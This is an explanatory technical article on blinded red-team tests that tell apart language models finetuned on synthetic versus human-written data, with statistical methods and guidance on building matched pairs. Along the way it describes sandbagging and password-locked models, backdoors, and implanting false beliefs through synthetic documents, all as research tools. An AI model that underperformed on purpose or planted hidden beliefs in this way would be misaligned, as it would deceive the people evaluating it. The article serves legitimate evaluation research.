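# Red-Team Tests for Telling Apart Models Trained on Synthetic and Real Data

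## What the test is and why it is run

A distinguishing test is a blinded exercise in which testers receive two language models and must say which of them learned from text that another model wrote. For example, a laboratory makes two copies of a base model, meaning a language model that has finished its general training. It trains the first copy further on 40,000 documents about Roman concrete that people wrote, drawn from journal articles, museum pages, engineering forums and old news reports. It trains the second on 40,000 documents on the same subject that another language model wrote, keeping the number of training steps and all other settings the same. Both copies can now explain how Roman builders made harbor walls that still stand. Testers then try to tell which copy is which using only the two finished models.

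Practitioners call this further training finetuning. Synthetic data are training data that a model generated, and real data are training data that people wrote or that came from real use. Of the two copies, the one finetuned on synthetic data is the synthetic-trained model, and the one finetuned on real data is the real-trained model. These names describe only the finetuning data. The base model was very likely already trained on some machine-written web pages, and both copies inherit whatever it learned from them.

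A referee who takes no part in the guessing tosses a coin to decide which model is A and which is B, and removes anything that would reveal the answer without testing, such as file names, timestamps and training logs. The testers, here called the red team, receive both models with a written statement of what they may do with them and for how long. They usually also have reference models whose training origin they know, and use these to learn what a synthetic-trained model looks like before they test A and B. They look for a tell, which is any feature that identifies the synthetic-trained model, whether or not it matters for the model's use. The referee reveals the answer only after they submit a verdict with a stated probability and their evidence. One correct verdict proves little because a random guess is right half the time, so the referee repeats the exercise with fresh pairs and scores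 the red team by its advantage, which runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

Most of these rules have a precedent in auditing games, where one team hides a property in a model and another team looks for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose in capability tests. A second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how any of the models had been trained. The searchers had 40 person-hours in a practice round, then 160 and 80 in the two phases of the final game. To win outright, they had to assign a credence of at least 90% that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% that each benign model was, and to back each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. A test with only two models, exactly one of them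 trained on synthetic data, doesn't need the separate limit for benign models, because accusing one model clears the other. The practice round is worth keeping because a single leaked file name would ruin a distinguishing test, and Taylor and colleagues used theirs to check the handover and look for gaps in their information barriers.

Here the red team is the side, whether people or programs, that tries to tell the models apart. In auditing games, the red team usually builds the models and the blue team does the detecting. The usage here also has some precedent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether "a red-team with arbitrary access to the weights" can find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that some trigger sets off.

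### Three questions that are easily confused

Whether a text is synthetic is a question about documents. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* gives a typical measurement. The researchers computed the probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to each of a set of Reddit replies, some written by people and some by a different model, GPT-4o-mini. The synthetic replies fell in the same high-probability region as Qwen3-8B's own output, while the human replies spread over a much wider and less probable range. A LessWrong post, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, instead compares how well several models write prompts that pass for real ones from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

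The red team tries to determine whether a model learned from synthetic text, without seeing the training documents. A detector of machine-written text is of little direct help, because both models' outputs are machine-written and even a perfect detector would return the same answer for both. Comparing the synthetic and real documents also doesn't show how much of the difference between them survives training. A model may still answer questions in its usual voice after training, with hardly any trace of an obvious stylistic quirk in the documents. But a faint quirk may add up over 40,000 documents.

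A separate question is whether a model can tell a test from real use. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes two established ways to measure this. Researchers can count how often the model writes in its reasoning that it may be under test, or they can show it a transcript afterwards and ask whether it was an audit. The first method misses a model that recognizes the test but doesn't write that it has. This ability matters for safety testing in general, but measuring it doesn't show where a model's training data came from.

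Published studies more often cover parts of the test than the whole. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, in which an auditor determines whether a finished classifier, text generator or statistical plot derives from data written by a language model. The auditor examines one artifact at a time, and the study covers only small models, excluding large language models as targets. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) provides the paired format. One team trains two models that perform almost identically on harmless data, one of them on data containing a hidden harmful behavior, and the other team must identify the compromised model. The format suits the test described here, but the difference to detect is whether the training data was synthetic or real.

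Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, score how well a language model can tell a finetuned model's outputs from those of its base model. They show this judge a few labeled examples of each model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then ask it to attribute new ones. They keep only problems that both models solved, so the solutions differ in reasoning but not in correctness. Accuracy near 50% means that the judge cannot tell the two models apart. But the base model has had no finetuning of this kind, so a high score may reflect finetuning in general rather than synthetic data.

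### Synthetic documents, model organisms and access

Wu and colleagues list the main reasons developers use synthetic data: it is cheap, it fills gaps in fields such as medicine where examples are scarce, it can rebalance a dataset in which some classes are rare, and it lowers the privacy risk of sharing sensitive records. The practice is older than language models. Early generators were statistical and captured which words tend to occur together, but not much of the meaning.

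Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses such data to try to make a model treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds, such as one where bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, then specific documents of each type, which it writes in full and revises after a critique. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of each document, mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and finetune a model on the mixture as if it were more of its original training text. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the claim too readily when the user asks about something else, which any red team could easily notice. The cake example also shows why the Roman concrete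 pair uses a true subject. Few people have ever seriously written that cakes bake at 450°F, so it would be hard to find enough real text to train a counterpart with that belief.

SDF is a common way to make a model organism. In AI safety, this term, borrowed from biology, means a model that researchers deliberately train to have some property, such as a hidden preference or a false belief, so that they can study the property or test methods of detecting it. There are three types, with different aims.

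- Worst-case organisms are as hard as their makers can manage for the safety method under trial. The hope is that a method that copes with them will also cope with anything that arises by accident. Password-locked models, which underperform unless the prompt contains a password, belong here.
- Natural organisms come out of a realistic training process, perhaps with one plausible alteration, and show that a failure can arise without anyone planting it. A standard example is emergent misalignment, where finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, leads to bad behavior in unrelated areas.
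- Constructed organisms have the property because researchers put it there directly, by a route that no developer would take with a product. Models with SDF beliefs are typical. The purpose is to learn how a model with that property behaves.

The boundaries between these types are not firm, and some researchers would reserve the name "model organism" for the natural type and call the planted ones trait models. The division still matters for a distinguishing test. A constructed organism is informative only to the extent that it resembles the real case, so a comparison is most useful for this type. A worst-case organism can look strange, as long as the strangeness doesn't make it easier to catch than the real thing, since it would then no longer be the worst case. A natural organism could serve as the real-trained member of a pair if its own training examples did not come from a model.

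The red team's access to the models affects what it can find. With black-box access, it sends prompts and reads the outputs, so it can ask both copies about volcanic ash and lime. Grey-box access adds the probabilities that a model assigns to its outputs, which would let the team check whether one copy predicts a museum page better than a model-written page on the same topic. White-box access lets the team inspect the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes between input and output. Papers define these levels differently. Wu and colleagues distinguish only black-box and white-box access, and one of their black-box methods reads a classifier's confidence scores, which counts as grey-box access here. The referee has to set the level in advance, since two models whose answers look the same may have clearly different activations.

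### What the test is for

One purpose is to check that a model organism can stand in for a case that arose naturally. Researchers use organisms to test interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's hidden behavior from its internals, and a tool's success on an organism matters only if it would carry over to natural cases. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that it would. The researchers trained 61 organisms from two small open models by seven methods, including SDF. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian dishes when the conversation turned to food. The researchers tuned the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points of a common benchmark. Even so, the success of the four interpretability tools varied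 widely with the training method. Organisms that learned their quirk from altered data inside the model's original training sequence, which is closer to how a quirk would arise in practice, were often harder to read than those that learned it in a separate step afterwards.

Equal behavior is therefore too weak a standard. The organism has to match the natural case in whatever the tool examines, usually its activations or its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that many organisms don't. On a scale where 100% means that the judge cannot tell an organism's reasoning from the base model's, 80 organisms from one public collection averaged 46.7%. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those with more natural reasoning were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words (correlation 0.58). An unnatural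 organism can thus make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better. Neither study isolates the origin of the data, because the training methods they compare also differ in the format of the examples and in the training objective. Both measure how detectable the effects of an organism's construction are, which is most of what a distinguishing test would have to find out.

A second purpose is to learn whether synthetic data can replace real data that are scarce or private. A hospital may be unable to release its records, and an engineer may have only a few hours of measurements from the machine a program will control. For this purpose, the models need to match in how well they perform on real cases. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) argues that for digital twins, which are detailed simulators of one particular physical system, nobody can establish from the simulator's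 output alone whether its data will help, and some evaluation on real data is unavoidable.

Being able to tell synthetic data from real data does not show whether a model trained on the synthetic data will work. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports a classifier that separated synthetic from real images well enough to suggest that the two kinds hardly overlap. It also describes a model deliberately trained on correctly labeled synthetic images and wrongly labeled real ones, whose poor performance on real images would not show up in a test on synthetic images alone. But among models trained in the ordinary way on only synthetic images, error on synthetic images was correlated with error on real ones. A red team might identify such a model at once, even though the model might still do its job. When the data is private, one way of telling the models apart relies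 on a difference the hospital should want. A tester who holds a genuine patient record may find that only the model trained on real data can complete it.

Auditors can also use the test when they suspect that a developer used synthetic data without saying so. Wu and colleagues name regulators, downstream users and language model providers as possible auditors. They might want to check because synthetic data can carry over the biases and factual errors of the model that wrote it, or because some providers forbid customers to build competing products from their models' output. California's AB 2013, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish, among other things, whether they used synthetic data generation in development. A working test would let outsiders check that declaration, which otherwise rests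 on the developer's word. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI asked a federal appeals court on November 18, 2026 to reverse a judge's refusal to block enforcement of the law against it, and that the court had published no decision by November 28.

An auditor looks for any difference caused by the synthetic data, even one that is trivial for the model's users. To find it, the auditor needs reference models that are similar to the suspect model. If the reference models learned from other topics or from another generator's output, the auditor may mistake that mismatch for a sign of synthetic data, or miss the sign altogether. Wu and colleagues mostly assume that the auditor can collect real data similar to the developer's and can guess which language model wrote the synthetic part, though they report that their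 methods still work well when either assumption fails. In practice, an auditor also has only the suspect model to examine, without a matched counterpart.

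## The distinguishing game and its statistics

The test is simplest when an auditor has one suspect model and no second model to compare it with. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines a game for this case that works for any two sources of training data. The format comes from cryptography, where a challenger hides a random bit and an adversary tries to guess it. For the Roman concrete models, the game runs as follows.

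1. The referee fixes two sources of documents, one real and one synthetic, and tosses a fair coin to choose between them.
2. The referee draws a corpus, for example 40,000 documents, from the chosen source.
3. The referee trains the base model on this corpus. A random seed decides details such as the order of the documents, but the procedure is the same whichever source the coin chose.
4. The red team receives the model, with the agreed access and an agreed budget of queries, computing time or working hours.
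5. The red team names a source, and the referee records whether the answer is right.

A source is a probability distribution over documents. The synthetic source is the generator model together with its prompts and settings, and the real source is a way of sampling from what people have written. The red team may know both sources well and draw its own documents from them to train reference models, but it doesn't see the corpus, the seed or the coin. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of task property inference, because the red team wants to learn about the training distribution as a whole, not a particular record. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) extends the game to any number of sources, which would cover estimating what share of a corpus was synthetic.

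In the two-model test, the referee trains one model on data from each source and uses the coin to decide which model becomes A.

### Advantage and total variation distance

When a fair coin picks the model, advantage is 2 × accuracy − 1, so a team that is right in 60% of trials has an advantage of 0.2. Salem and colleagues give a general form, (accuracy − G)/(1 − G), where G is the accuracy that testers could reach without seeing the model. If an auditor knows that three quarters of the models under review were trained on synthetic data, answering "synthetic" every time gives a G of 75%, and an accuracy of 80% is an advantage of 0.2. Suri and Evans use the absolute value, so a tester who is reliably wrong also gets a positive score, having found a real difference but swapped the labels.

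Average accuracy does not show whether a tester is very reliable in a few cases. A tester who recognizes one synthetic-trained model in ten with certainty and guesses on the rest has an accuracy barely above 50%. An auditor who wants to accuse a developer may still prefer this tester to one who is right 60% of the time but never certain. For this reason, Salem and colleagues also mention measuring the share of true cases a tester catches while making very few false accusations.

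The largest advantage any tester could have is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let S be the distribution of models trained on the synthetic source, and R the distribution of models trained on the real source. Any method the red team uses amounts to choosing a set B of possible models to label synthetic. The coin picks each source half the time, so the method's accuracy is ½ S(B) + ½ (1 − R(B)), and its advantage is S(B) − R(B). The total variation distance between S and R is the largest value of this difference over all sets B. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ (1 + the distance).

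Suppose 30% of synthetic-trained models and 10% of real-trained models end their answers with a summary, and they differ in nothing else. The distance is 0.2. A team that answers "synthetic" whenever it sees the summary is right 60% of the time, and no other method can do better.

A second model never makes the task harder, because the red team could ignore it. If the referee trains the two models independently and the distance for one model is d, the red team's best advantage with both is between d and 2d − d². In the summary example, the second model doesn't raise the 60% limit on accuracy. A second model helps a little when the feature is graded. For example, if average answer length follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of model, and the best accuracy with one model is 60%, the best with two is 64%.

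### Why training cannot add distance

Training cannot make two sources easier to tell apart than their corpora already were. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, states for any randomized mapping.

Suppose first that the random seed is fixed, so training maps each corpus to exactly one model. Let B be any set of possible models, and let C be the set of corpora that lead to a model in B. The model is in B exactly when the corpus is in C, so switching from one source to the other changes the probability of B by the same amount as the probability of C. That change cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two corpus distributions, which is the largest such change over all sets of corpora.

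When the seed varies again, it has the same distribution for both sources, so the change for B is an average of changes that are all within the limit, and the average is within it too. This holds for every set B, so the distance between the models is at most the distance between the corpora. In practical terms, anyone who holds the corpus could do at least as well as the red team by training a model on it and copying the red team's method.

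Models trained on indistinguishable corpora are therefore indistinguishable too. By the same argument, more access to the model cannot hurt the best possible tester. Output probabilities are computed from the weights, and written answers are generated from those probabilities, so the best white-box tester does at least as well as the best grey-box tester, who does at least as well as the best black-box tester. In practice, a team may still do worse with the weights than with a few good questions.

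The proof no longer holds if the training procedure depends on the source. If a laboratory trains for longer on synthetic data, the red team may detect the longer training. Suri and Evans found signs of a similar problem in earlier research on telling training sets apart. They used a meta-classifier, a program that reads the weights of many models and learns to predict which source each was trained on. They reproduced the reported accuracies with the earlier experimental designs. When they instead drew the datasets at random, gave both sources the same amount of data, and kept the testers' data separate from the trainer's, the accuracy fell significantly. The earlier meta-classifiers may have been detecting some other difference between the datasets.

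The converse of the inequality fails, because training can remove differences. Suppose the synthetic and real documents are alike except that every synthetic one has curly quotation marks and every real one has straight marks. If the laboratory's software converts all the marks to straight ones before training, the two models have exactly the same distribution, even though anyone who sees the raw files can tell the sources apart every time. A red team's failure to tell the models apart therefore does not show that the corpora were alike.

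The loss can be large in practice. Suri and Evans trained small models on datasets that differed in one property, such as the share of women, and measured how accurately various attacks could tell two values apart. They then converted each accuracy into the number of training records an ideal tester would need to see to match it. Telling a 50% share from a 52% share with 95% accuracy corresponds to about 42 records, while telling 50% from 100% takes only two or three.

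The best attacks on models trained on 3,200 census records to predict income did about as well, at the median, as an ideal tester given 0.2 of a record. They reached 75% accuracy only when the shares of women in the two training distributions differed by at least 50 percentage points, a difference that anyone with the records could find by counting. For models trained on a citation network of 97,000 papers, where the attacks inferred the average number of links, the median was 30.6 records. Better attacks may exist, so these figures are lower limits on how much the models leaked. The experiments follow the game closely, but they test one model at a time and include no synthetic source. A language model may well leak more than a classifier, because it writes long answers instead of returning a single label.

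### Small differences across many documents

The inequality would be a strong guarantee if a laboratory could show that its two corpora were nearly indistinguishable, but laboratories usually compare single documents. Suppose the distance between the distributions of single synthetic and real documents is 0.001, so that the best possible detector would classify a document correctly 50.05% of the time. Because the models learn from the whole corpus, even a distance this small does not guarantee that the models will be hard to tell apart.

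For 10,000 independently drawn documents, the total variation distance between the corpora is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which rules out nothing because this distance never exceeds 1. Kontorovich proved a lower bound of about 0.18 times the distance per document times the square root of the number of documents, which here is 0.18 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.018. The best possible accuracy for a test that sees the whole corpus is therefore between 51% and 100%. The distance per document cannot narrow this range much further, as two cases with the same 0.001 per document show.

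- **A rare tell.** One synthetic document in a thousand contains a leftover chatbot phrase that no real document ever contains. The chance that none of 10,000 synthetic documents has the phrase is about 1 in 22,000, so a tester who searches for it is almost always right.
- **A faint tell.** A slight habit of style appears in 50.05% of synthetic documents and 49.95% of real ones. Among 10,000 documents the expected counts are 5,005 and 4,995, but chance alone moves each count by about 50. The best tester is right only 54% of the time.

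A tester needs about 1,600 documents to reach 90% accuracy with the rare tell and about 1.6 million with the faint one. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that separates such cases. It assigns each document a score, (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of that document under the two sources. A document that only one source could produce scores 1 or −1, and one equally likely under both scores 0. Up to a constant factor, the distance between the corpora is the expected square root of the sum of the squared scores, capped at 1. The faint tell gives every document a score of 0.001 or −0.001, and the formula returns 0.1. The rare tell gives a few documents a score of 1, which is enough to reach the cap.

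These calculations assume independent documents, but generated documents often aren't independent. One prompt may yield hundreds of variations on the same outline. In an extreme case, a laboratory could draw one real document at random and copy it 10,000 times. Each copy alone is an ordinary real document, with a distance of 0, so comparing single documents can't detect the repetition, even though it would be obvious to anyone who looked at the whole corpus.

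The choice of distance also matters. Some guarantees for synthetic data use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the examples from one source must move to match those from the other. If a simulator rounds its temperature readings to three decimals and the real sensor doesn't, each reading has to move by at most 0.0005 degrees, so the Wasserstein distance is tiny. But the total variation distance is 1 or very close to it, because a tester only has to look at the fourth decimal. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* proves that a small Wasserstein distance gives no general guarantee for performance either. However small the distance is, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that fails on real data as badly as the deliberately mistrained image classifier did.

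Training may still erase even a large distance between corpora, but a good score on single documents cannot replace a test of the models.

### Limits on the testers' computation

Total variation distance measures how well a tester could do with unlimited time and exact knowledge of both distributions. Nobody can write down the distribution of models that a training run might produce, so the distance cannot be computed, and a red team's true advantage is only a lower bound on it. In theory, two models can also differ even when no efficient tester can tell them apart.

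A claim about a distinguishing test should therefore state the limits under which it holds. Salem and colleagues say that most formal games set no such limits, and describe how to add them. For example, the referee can put the model behind an interface that stops answering after an agreed number of queries. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) includes a query budget, a computing budget and a class of testers in its definition. It measures advantage as the distance of accuracy from ½, so its values are half those on the scale used here.

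### The pair is the unit, not the query

The accuracy in the game is an average over everything that happens by chance between the coin toss and the verdict. *Distribution inference risks* includes the draw of the training data, the randomness in training and any randomness in the tester's method. To estimate the average, the referee has to repeat all of these steps. Suri and Evans trained 1,000 models per source for each dataset, which was feasible because the models were small.

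A thousand queries to one pair of models still give a sample of only one pair. They can establish that A gives longer answers than B, but two models trained on real data with different seeds may also differ in length. More queries to the same two models won't show whether the synthetic data caused the difference.

New seeds alone are not enough either. Suppose the referee generates one synthetic corpus, collects one real corpus, and trains 20 pairs of models on them with 20 different seeds. Even if the two sources are identical, the corpora will differ by accident, perhaps because one has more about harbors and the other more about domes. If the red team notices that one model in each pair prefers harbors, and always guesses that this model was trained on synthetic data, it will get all 20 pairs right or all 20 wrong, with an even chance of each. A score of 20 out of 20 is therefore no stronger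 evidence than a correct guess on a single pair.

Each pair needs its own generated corpus and its own real corpus. If some pairs have to share corpora, the analyst can estimate the effective number of independent pairs with a standard formula from survey statistics. When each group of m pairs shares the same corpora and results within a group have a correlation r, the effective number is the total number of pairs divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 150 pairs in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the effective number is about 27.

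Fresh corpora are expensive, and there may not be enough real documents to build them. At 40,000 documents per corpus, 150 pairs would require six million human-written documents about Roman concrete. The referee could use smaller corpora, or choose a different subject for each pair. Using different subjects would also keep the result from depending on one topic. If every synthetic corpus comes from the same language model with the same prompts, the result still holds only for that model and those prompts.

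### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose the red team gets 15 out of 20 independent pairs right. A team that only guesses would get 15 or more right with a probability of about 0.02. This one-sided p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 14 correct, it would be 0.058. A test needs at least five pairs to get below the threshold, and with five the team must get every pair right, which gives a p-value of 1/32.

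The result shows that the team can do better than guessing, but not how much better. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 51% to 91%, so its advantage could be anywhere from almost zero to above 0.8. A test with twenty pairs can also easily miss a real ability, because a team whose true accuracy is 70% gets 15 or more right only 42% of the time.

If the red team gets 10 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 27% to 73%. A laboratory could not conclude from this that its models are indistinguishable, because the result is also compatible with a team that is right 70% of the time.

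These intervals come from exact binomial probabilities. The usual method takes the average plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which requires many independent observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that evaluations of language models rarely meet this condition, and finds that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also perform poorly. For a team that scores 20 out of 20, the usual method gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the exact interval runs from 83% to 100%.

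#### Equivalence tests

To show that two kinds of model are practically indistinguishable, the referee needs an equivalence test. This test assumes that the team's accuracy is at or above a chosen margin, such as 60%, and looks for evidence that it is lower, whereas an ordinary test assumes that the team is guessing and looks for evidence that it is not. The referee has to fix the margin before the test, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin to fit them.

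With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the following numbers of pairs give an 80% chance of passing when the team is guessing. They are based on the normal approximation, which is adequate for planning.

| Accuracy to rule out | Advantage | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | about 35 |
| 65% | 0.3 | about 65 |
| 60% | 0.2 | about 150 |
| 55% | 0.1 | about 615 |

Calculated with exact probabilities, the figure for 60% is slightly higher, at just under 160. Ruling out an advantage half as large takes about four times as many pairs. To also rule out a team that is reliably wrong, the referee has to show that the accuracy lies between 40% and 60%, which raises the number from 150 to about 210. With only 20 pairs, the referee can conclude that a team's accuracy is below 60% only if the team gets seven or fewer right. A team that is guessing does this only 13% of the time, so a test this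 small will usually be inconclusive.

#### Trying many methods

Red teams try many methods, and some will succeed by luck. If researchers test 20 independent, useless methods at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of methods. With 20 methods the threshold becomes 0.0025, and a method must get 17 of 20 pairs right instead of 15. A team can avoid the correction by trying everything on practice pairs and committing to one method, or to one rule for combining several, before it sees the test pairs.

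To claim equivalence, a team has to show that each of its methods falls below 60%. It can test each method at the ordinary 5% level, because a single failure defeats the whole claim. But the claim is less likely to succeed when every test has to pass. With 150 pairs and five independent methods that do no better than chance, each test passes about 80% of the time, but all five pass only about a third of the time.

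## Building a fair pair of models

The distinguishing game assumes that both models go through the same training and differ only in where their documents came from. If a laboratory's synthetic documents are three times as long as its human ones, the red team may notice that one model gives longer answers, guess that it was trained on synthetic data, and be right about every pair. The team would have noticed the same difference if people had written both sets and the laboratory had asked one group of writers for longer documents. Answer length is then a false tell, because it identifies the right model as a result of how the laboratory built the pair.

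A threefold difference in length is realistic. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human-written finetuning data with responses generated by several language models, which were about three times as long on average. The vocabulary of the generated responses also grew much more slowly as the amount of text increased, and the human text was harder for the models to predict before finetuning.

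The laboratory should remove only some of these differences. It can change the length with one instruction to the generator, so a difference in length reveals little about synthetic data in general. The narrower vocabulary is harder to change, and editing the documents until the vocabularies matched would remove part of what the test is meant to detect. A reasonable rule is to match the properties that the laboratory could have chosen for both sources, and to keep the differences that the generator produces by itself.

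Some cases fall in between. One team that uses SDF heavily found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its generated documents. The generator had chosen the name on its own, but the team could largely prevent this by putting random names in the prompts. A laboratory that wants a demanding test would do the same. An auditor examining a finished product can't assume that its developer did, so the name is fair evidence for the auditor.

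### What to match

Both models need to start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights). Szablewski and colleagues started some of their organisms from a checkpoint taken before the base model's last stage of training and others from one taken after it, which suited their purpose of comparing training procedures. In a distinguishing test, however, a red team with the weights could work out which public checkpoint each model came from and tell the models apart without learning anything about the data.

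**Number of tokens and document length.** A token is a word or part of a word. Slocum and colleagues generated documents averaging about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them come to 20 million tokens. Other practitioners reach the same total with 9,600 documents of about 2,100 tokens each. If a laboratory matched only the number of documents, one model could be trained on four times as much text as the other. This difference could determine the test's result, because beliefs implanted by SDF typically appear between one and five million tokens. If one corpus falls below that range and the other above it, a few questions about the subject will tell the models apart.

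The human and synthetic documents should match in individual length as well as in total length. If the human documents are shorter, the laboratory needs more of them to reach the same total, and the model trained on them gets more beginnings, more endings and probably more variety. The simplest solution is to ask the generator for one document of the same length as each human one. The laboratory should then check the lengths of the generated documents. One SDF user found that many generated documents stopped mid-sentence after 200 or 300 words, and traced the problem to an output-format setting. A model trained on such documents may also learn to stop mid-sentence.

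If a laboratory has only 2,000 human documents and trains on each of them 20 times, the fair comparison is with 2,000 synthetic documents also repeated 20 times, not with 40,000 different ones used once, because repetition can itself affect the model. Slocum and colleagues repeated synthetic documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. This did no harm for plausible claims, but belief in one very implausible claim fell from 80% to 50%. Repetition also makes a model more likely to recite its training text.

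**Topics and facts.** If only one corpus discusses volcanic ash, the red team can identify the model trained on it by asking about ash. Matching the corpora by topic may still leave the facts unequal. Synthetic documents usually all follow one description of the subject, while human authors contradict each other, make mistakes and mention the important point in passing. Slocum and colleagues took synthetic documents that were vague, inconsistent and full of placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a model revise them in different ways. Making the documents more consistent and direct strengthened the implanted belief substantially, and much more than making them more realistic did. A human corpus will therefore probably teach a claim more weakly than a synthetic corpus of the same size, and the red team may recognize the model trained on real data by its weaker belief in the claim.

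**Order.** In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another, each about different people identified by made-up names. Afterwards, a simple classifier that read the model's activations could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people left out of the classifier's training. After 30 more passes through all six sets shuffled together, the accuracy was still about 63%. Training longer on a set shifted its activations in the same direction as training on it more recently.

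A laboratory could create such a trace by accident, for example by shuffling the synthetic documents with web pages but training on the human documents last. The experiment compares facts inside one model, so it doesn't establish whether a red team could use the trace to tell two models apart. Shuffling both corpora in the same way should prevent the trace. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-baking organisms with the data in other random orders, the results of their interpretability tools barely changed, although these organisms were already hard to interpret.

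**Optimizer settings.** The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Its main settings are the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each adjustment. Many laboratories also use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on its rank. Slocum and colleagues found that an add-on of rank 1 implanted beliefs much less well than one of rank 64 after a single pass through the documents, but caught up after ten passes. If the settings differ, the red team can look for the model whose weights moved further. Laboratories often tune the settings separately for each dataset, but for a fair pair they need to choose one configuration in advance and use it for both models.

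**Strength of the trained behavior.** If one model shows the behavior more often, the red team can tell the two apart by counting how often it appears. But the same amount of training on two corpora may produce different strengths, so a laboratory often has to choose between matching the amount of training and matching the strength of the behavior. Szablewski and colleagues faced this problem when they built what is probably the closest published approximation to a fair pair, and they matched how often the models showed the behavior. They trained models to bring up submarines in military conversations, using two kinds of data. For one kind, they took prompts and answers from public datasets and had a language model rewrite the answers to include submarines. For the other, the language model wrote both the prompts and the answers. The models trained on wholly generated data were generally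 harder to read with interpretability tools.

The comparison has two problems. Both kinds of organism were trained on answers written at least partly by a model, and the researchers had to train them differently to reach the same strength. In the version trained only on example conversations, the two organisms mentioned submarines in about 75% and 74% of military answers, but the first was trained on 1,040 examples and the second on 2,688, at a learning rate 2.5 times as high. The heavier training could account for some or all of the difference in readability.

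The quantity to match depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to replace real records should keep the amount of training equal, because it needs to know if synthetic records give a weaker result. A laboratory checking a model organism should match the strength of the behavior, and can then test whether the unequal training matters. To do this, it trains two models on real data, with the same difference in the amount of training, and gives them to the red team as an extra pair. If the red team confidently calls the more heavily trained model synthetic, it has been mistaking the effects of extra training for signs of synthetic data.

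**Share of unrelated data.** When every document concerns the same subject, a constant bias toward that subject can improve a model's predictions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that this bias leaves a trace in the activations even on unrelated text. Adding one ordinary web page for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably in three small models, though in one of them the implanted belief weakened as well. A laboratory that adds web pages to only one corpus therefore makes the model trained on the other corpus easier to spot.

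Adding unrelated data doesn't always make a quirk harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data and made eight comparisons using one interpretability tool. The quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two, and remained about equally hard in the other four.

The added text also leaves its own traces. Wang and colleagues mixed general chat data into the training of organisms with a planted medical bias, and in all six comparisons this made the organisms' reasoning on school mathematics easier to tell from the starting model's. After training on a chat dataset full of bullet points, the models used bulleted lists in 11.1% of their solutions, compared with 1.5% for the starting model. Models trained on the chat data alone were about as easy to recognize. Both members of a pair therefore need the same added documents in the same proportion.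 Human documents may also contain more off-topic text than synthetic ones, so the laboratory should compare how much of each document is on topic.

### When no real counterpart exists

For many model organisms, including the one with the false belief about cakes, nobody can build a counterpart trained on real data because no such data exists. A laboratory can use several substitutes, but each tests something somewhat different.

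The most direct way to build the pair is to choose a true subject and collect human documents about it, as in the Roman concrete example. But the base model was probably already trained on many of the journal articles and museum pages, whereas the synthetic documents are new to it. The real-trained model may then recite its documents better because of this earlier exposure, not because people wrote them.

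Using events that happened after the base model's training data ended avoids this problem, because neither model could have learned about them beforehand. For some of the false claims they implanted, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising news from this period, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and trained models to believe that it had not happened. A laboratory could instead teach the true version, training one model on news reports and the other on synthetic reports of the same event. It would still have to make sure that people wrote the news reports, which is harder for recent text than for old text.

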